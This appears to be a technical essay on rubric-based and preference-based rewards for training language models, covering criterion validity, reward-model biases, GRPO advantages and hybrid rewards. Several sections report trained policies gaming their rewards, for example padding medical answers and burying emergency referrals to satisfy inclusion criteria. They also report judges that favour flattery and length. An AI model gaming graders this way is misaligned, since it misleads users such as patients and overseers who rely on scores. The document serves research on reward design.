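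A criterion that separates responses doesn't necessarily matter. *EvoRubric* (2026) warns that it may contain a requirement the task doesn't support. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose among revised criteria by how well each one separated six responses and how consistently different judges applied it. When they checked whether the chosen criteria suited the task, 17.84% failed. Applying the check before choosing removed all of these, but raised average accuracy only from 49.00% to 49.93%.

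Unsuitable criteria can do much more damage when they dominate a rubric. In *C2* (2026), a Qwen3 judge was 61.0% accurate without a rubric, 74.7% with rubrics rated high-quality and 49.3% with rubrics rated low-quality. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) offers a partial safeguard by rewarding the model that writes the criteria only when they both separate responses and correlate with correct answers. This works where a program can check the final answer, which isn't possible for the lawyer's question.

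### What expert review could add

An expert can judge whether a criterion matters, is accurate, and has a reasonable weight. A lawyer would keep the criterion about preserving the video and delete the one about headings. The lawyer might also narrow "discusses each argument in depth" to "explains what the prosecution must prove about the client's intent", which is harder to satisfy with padding.

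There are established ways to organize such a review. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote to keep or delete each criterion, and it survives with at least two votes. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recommends the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here n is the number of experts, out of N, who call the criterion essential. If nine of twelve do, the ratio is 0.5. The vote measures agreement about the criterion's importance, which a test of separation does not measure.

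Experts can also make the comparisons. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians compared three to five machine-written medical notes, picked the best and worst, and wrote criteria. A rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score. This method bases the rubric on a clinician's judgment, but it doesn't test each criterion. A rubric that separates the best note from the worst may still give two good notes the same score.

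None of the papers on the four main methods described here reports an expert review of the new criteria. *RuACT* states that all its evaluations relied on language models. The closest measurements are of criteria that models wrote or adapted without comparing responses. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), clinicians marked 16.9% of the criteria for spine cases as irrelevant, compared with 6.0% for obesity cases. The paper attributes this difference partly to how willing each group of clinicians was to edit. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes, but specialists had already revised them.

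Researchers can't apply those rates to criteria written from close comparisons, because such criteria may be more precise or more trivial. To measure the benefit of review, they could ask experts which new criteria to keep, without showing them the responses that prompted each one. They could then train one policy with all the criteria and another with only those the experts kept.

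## Preference reward models when all the responses are good

A preference reward model could also rank eight good memos on the New Hampshire charge in eight quick passes, without new comparisons or criteria. Bias in such models was one of the arguments for using rubrics. But the models learn from annotators' choices, which reflect everything the annotators noticed, including faults that no criterion covers, so a preference model might capture what a rubric leaves out.

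### The same formula, applied at different times

Preference models and rubric-anchored comparison both start from relative labels, and both commonly use the Bradley-Terry model to turn them into scores. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual training loss for a labeled pair:

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

This equals −log P(winner beats loser). A Bradley-Terry fit to a single group minimizes the same quantity, plus a term that pulls scores toward zero. But a fit to four memos adjusts only four scores, which apply only to those memos. Training a reward model adjusts a network's weights over thousands of prompts, and the network then scores memos that no annotator has seen.

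Neither method has a fixed zero point. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the Bradley-Terry objective constrains only the differences between scores, so a score of 7 doesn't establish that a memo is good.

A reward model gives each response one number, so its rankings can't contain a cycle. It would almost certainly score one of the earlier memos A, B and C highest, even though the pairwise verdicts don't determine a winner.

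A judge making an anchored comparison has the criteria in its prompt, so a developer can change them quickly by editing the prompt. A reward model's criteria are spread through its weights, and changing them takes new labels and more training. The judge also compares the current policy's responses directly, while the reward model extrapolates from older pairs, often written by other models. Liu and colleagues find that many reward models still generalize poorly when the subject, difficulty or format changes. The judge is also a frozen model with learned biases, but it has no scorer fitted to a particular set of old responses. It costs more to run, because the developer pays for many more calls, each covering two long texts.

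### What a preference leaves out

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues for grading one response and one criterion at a time, because criterion marks imply a preference but can't be recovered from it. If memo A meets all five criteria and memo B misses only the eight-point one, A wins 37 to 29. Someone who learns only that A won can't tell which criterion B missed, or whether it missed any.

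But when both memos pass, the ten marks are all "yes" and imply a tie, so the single preference is the only label that distinguishes the memos.

Xie and colleagues also show that a learned scorer can grade against explicit criteria. They gave the small model Qwen3-1.7B a question, a response and one criterion, then trained a linear classifier to predict GPT-4o's mark from the model's internal state. With this classifier as the reward, a policy's rubric score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts as the reward, the policy reached 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long.

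The reward uses the classifier's probability without rounding it to pass or fail, so eight memos that all pass will get slightly different scores, such as 0.97 and 0.91. These differences may not be a good way to break ties, because the classifier learned only to predict whether a response meets a criterion. A higher probability may mean only that one memo states the point more plainly, even though another argues it better.

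When people checked GPT-4o's labels, they agreed with 90.9% of the marks, weighted by importance, and with 96.0% of the preferences implied by the totals. The disagreements were mostly about softer criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity. Two good memos are likely to differ in those ways, which is another reason for caution.

### Correct answers that should tie

RewardBench 2 directly tests how reward models treat equally good answers. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. One part of a model's score depends on whether it rates every correct answer above every wrong one, and the other on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

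Suppose a model scores "red" 5, "green" 2 and "brown" 1, and only "brown" is wrong. It passes the first part but fails the second, because the gap between the two correct answers (3) is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown" (1). With scores of 5, 4.6 and 1, it would pass both.

Among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, Ties scores ranged from 67.2 to 90.6. The model with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2. Language-model judges had the two highest scores, 90.1 and 90.6, but also the lowest, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the type of scorer evidently doesn't determine the score.

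Malik and colleagues want the training signal for correctness to be stronger than any signal that favors one correct answer over another. Whether a reward model with a good Ties score provides such a signal depends on the training algorithm. The table shows what GRPO does with scores from a reward model that passes the Ties test.

| Group | Scores | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| three correct, one wrong | 5.0, 4.9, 4.8, 1.0 | 0.64, 0.58, 0.52, −1.73 |
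| four correct | 5.0, 4.9, 4.8, 4.7 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

The small spread among the correct answers hardly matters in the first group. In the second, unless the developer leaves out the division by the standard deviation, GRPO magnifies the spread as it does any small bonus, and the policy learns to say "red" and avoid "yellow".

The Ties test is also of limited use here because its correct answers are interchangeable, whereas two passing memos may differ in quality. A model that gave every passing memo the same score would do perfectly on a Ties test but wouldn't help break ties. Yue and colleagues excluded the Ties subset from their tests of rubric-guided judges because it didn't fit their setting, so their results on RewardBench 2 don't show how such judges treat equally good answers.

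### Surface features that reward models learn

Memos that pass a rubric seldom have identical wording, so a reward model can score them differently because of style even when their content is equal. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites cancels most side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

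Four reward models and three language-model judges then judged the same pairs. Overall, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models did worse than chance, disagreeing with the majority on more than half of the pairs.

A strong preference was not always a bias. The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of cases, but people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The models chose longer versions in 60.1% of cases.

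The problem may come from the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had picked it only slightly more often than not (54.4% of the time). For lists, the figure was 65.5%. On the rewritten pairs, which exaggerated such features, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices, a mild dislike, but +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Such a bias matters most among the top responses, which are close in quality and where errors also harm a policy most.

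The problem persists when a judge replaces the reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. These judges date from 2025 or earlier and had no rubric for the question.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the reward models' biases by training them on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labeled as worse. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on a general benchmark barely changed. The training only partly fixes the problem, and a developer has to know which features to exaggerate. Adding a line about flattery to a judge's prompt is much easier, but the earlier experiments with instructions to ignore length give little reason to expect it to help much.

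### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model may rank good responses correctly and still teach slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a model gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores, both the reward and the true quality rise slowly in training. The reason is visible in a basic policy-gradient update, which weights each response by its distance from the mean reward:

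update = average of (r − mean) × g

Here g is the change to the policy that makes the response more probable. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of the update is at most sd(r) × G, where sd(r) is the standard deviation of the rewards and G is the root-mean-square size of g.

Suppose one reward model scores four memos 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, in the correct order. A second gives the same memos 0.9, 1.0, 0.3 and 0, which reverses the top two. The second model is less accurate, but the standard deviation of its scores is 37 times as large, so it allows a much larger update. It may well be better for training a policy that still writes two bad memos in four.

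The same reward model can also give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so no reward model is best for every policy. A reward model can therefore train a policy well early on and poorly later, once all the responses are good, without becoming less accurate.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, removes this brake, and so does using ranks, but neither makes the order of the responses more accurate. Since the algorithm can supply spread by itself, a tie-breaker for good responses needs accuracy at least as much as spread.

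Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, which depends only on the order of the scores each model gives the responses. A model's benchmark score predicted the results well (a correlation of 0.87). They then trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 of the models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to roughly the same level, about 60, and some of the models with the highest benchmark scores often failed to improve it.

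Malik and colleagues attribute those failures to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Results dropped when the two started from different base models or when their training prompts came from different sources. So a developer who wants to rank passing memos can't simply download the top reward model on a leaderboard.

### Holistic preference as a check on the rubric

Even a biased preference can help reveal what a rubric has missed. For example, in a medical test by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

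The reversal is less surprising given how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of correctness and prohibition criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

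The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and prohibitions. Excluding prompts where either panel tied, judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on about 57% of prompts, compared with 82% in the main test.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B in four domains. Two judges compared each pair of answers in both orders, without a rubric. The table shows how often the untrained model won, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order.

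| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The reversal appeared in medicine under both judges. In dialogue and writing, both judges preferred the trained policy, though Luna preferred it only narrowly in dialogue. In science, the judges had opposite preferences.

A separate measure supports the medical result. Physicians had written general criteria, such as stating an emergency referral clearly, that were not used in training. Scores on those criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0 as the score on the question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in verbose text.

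The science result shows the risk of using any single judge as the check. DeepSeek preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs. But when DeepSeek graded the answers on separate qualities, at most 1% of the trained answers it had preferred passed for avoiding repetition and unhelpful material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. DeepSeek apparently gave the extra completeness more weight than the added length, and Luna did not. A holistic preference includes a trade-off between completeness and length, even though nobody has specified it.

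These policies were also far from meeting every criterion. By the end of training, the one in Mahmoud and colleagues' main test met about 43% of the rubric by weight. The experiments therefore show what rubrics can miss, but they don't measure how well a judge ranks passing responses. They do support an easy precaution, which is to occasionally compare the current policy's responses with those of its starting point, without the rubric, and read the pairs on which this comparison and the rubric disagree.

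### Whether length explains the reversals

Judges often favor longer answers, and the trained medical policies wrote the longer answers in both studies. In Mahmoud and colleagues' test, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A bias toward length would have helped the trained policy, so it can't have caused the preference for the untrained model and may have hidden part of it.

The opposite bias is a more serious possibility, because the judges' instructions encouraged it. The "rubric-free" judges didn't see the criteria for the question, but Mahmoud and colleagues still had them score completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety from 1 to 7 before giving an overall score. The trained policy scored 2.91 points lower than the untrained model on conciseness, by far its largest deficit, and 0.79 lower on average across all five qualities. Leaving out conciseness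 reduces the average gap to 0.26. Leaving out relevance as well, because padding also appears in its scale, makes the two models practically equal.

Length probably affected the score for factual correctness too. The scale counted false claims, giving a 5 for one or two errors and a 1 for five or more, so an answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate would score worse. Answers that met more of the criteria that reward inclusion tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not to have a higher error rate (−0.01). The penalty may still be fair, because a patient who reads five false claims is worse off than one who reads two, whatever the length of the answer.

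Comparing the four training runs also suggests that length is a large part of the story but not all of it.

| Domain and training judge | Growth in answer length | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| science, GPT-4o-mini | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| science, GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

Within each domain, the run whose answers grew more lost more quality. But the science policy trained with the weaker judge lost more quality than the medical policy trained with the stronger judge, even though the science policy's answers grew less.

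*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests length more directly, using the physicians' general criteria.

| Medical policy | Average length in characters | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | 3,000 | 54.1 |
| rubric reward | 11,700 | 26.0 |
| rubric reward, half the length limit | 6,800 | 27.1 |
| rubric reward, strong penalty for leaving the starting policy | 4,100 | 49.3 |
| grouped criteria | 9,800 | 36.8 |

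Shortening answers by 42% recovered almost none of the lost score. Grouping the criteria, so that a response earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it, led to higher scores than the length limit did, even though the answers were longer. The researchers therefore attribute the problem to adding up separate criteria, which lets a policy make up for a missed diagnosis with several easy reminders. When they grouped the original criteria without rewriting them, the score was still 34.9, so the wording of the criteria can't account for most of the improvement.

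This is good evidence that a shorter limit doesn't fix a bad reward. It doesn't fully separate length from quality, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The one trained policy that wrote at nearly the original length also recovered most of the original score, though the paper attributes this to the penalty stopping it from learning. The blind judges' instructions also mentioned unnecessary length, as did the instructions Mahmoud and colleagues used.

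In dialogue, the usual bias toward longer answers may have favored the trained policy. Both judges preferred its answers, but when DeepSeek scored four qualities separately, the average fell by 7.1 points, mostly because of repetition and unhelpful material. In writing, the same average rose by 16.0 points, which independently supports the preference for the trained policy there.

### Training on both kinds of reward

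If a rubric and a holistic preference miss different aspects of quality, training on both might cover more of them. *RLMR* did this with a constraint check and a writing reward model. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) combines a full rubric with a preference model and tries to avoid rewarding the same thing twice.

They first sort the rubric's criteria into broad qualities, such as factual reliability and communication style, and standardize each quality's scores within the group. They treat the preference score as one more quality and remove the part that the rubric scores predict. With a single rubric quality d, a preference score p and a correlation of ρ between them, what remains is

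u = (p − ρd) / √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose ρ is 0.6 and two memos have a preference score of 1. The memo with a rubric score of 1 gets (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5, because its preference score was partly predictable from its rubric score. The memo with a rubric score of −1 gets 1.6 / 0.8 = 2, because the preference model rates it highly for reasons the rubric doesn't capture. The method averages the result with the rubric qualities and standardizes the total.

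Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts. GPT-4.1 mini graded the responses against the rubrics, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B provided the preference scores. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard v2.

| Reward | Best checkpoint | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | 61.75 | 61.75 |
| rubric | 70.79 | 67.41 |
| rubric, with qualities weighted equally | 74.25 | 72.46 |
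| preference model | 78.03 | 77.08 |
| rubric plus preference, simple sum | 79.00 | 78.12 |
| equal qualities plus preference | 79.03 | 78.13 |
| equal qualities plus preference, overlap removed | 81.20 | 79.58 |

Most of the gain came from the preference model, which by itself beat the rubric by 9.67 points late in training. Adding the rubric contributed only about one more point until Xia and colleagues removed the overlap. The full method finished 2.50 points ahead of the preference model alone. The published scores have no error bars, so the 2.50-point lead is less certain than the 9.67-point lead.

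The choice of benchmark probably favored the preference model. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers in chat, which is close to what the Skywork model learned to predict. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, rubrics instead did much better than a Skywork model on benchmarks that included mathematics, code and knowledge. Xia and colleagues tested the combination only in chat, because they had no ready-made preference models for science or medicine. They report answer lengths for the two rubric-only methods but not for the policies trained on preferences, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from longer answers.

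In an all-pass group, all of these combinations produce the same advantages as the preference model alone. Every response has the same rubric scores, so each standardized rubric score is zero and u is the preference score divided by a constant, which the final standardization removes. The simple sum adds 1 to every preference score, which doesn't change the advantages either. The rubric therefore restrains the preference model's bias toward jargon or vagueness only while some responses still fail.

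A developer could instead use the combination for mixed groups and switch to anchored comparison when every response passes, so that the judge at least has the criteria. The preference model could then stay out of the reward and serve as an outside check. It can't do both jobs well, because a policy trained to raise its scores will tend to score well whether or not the answers have improved.
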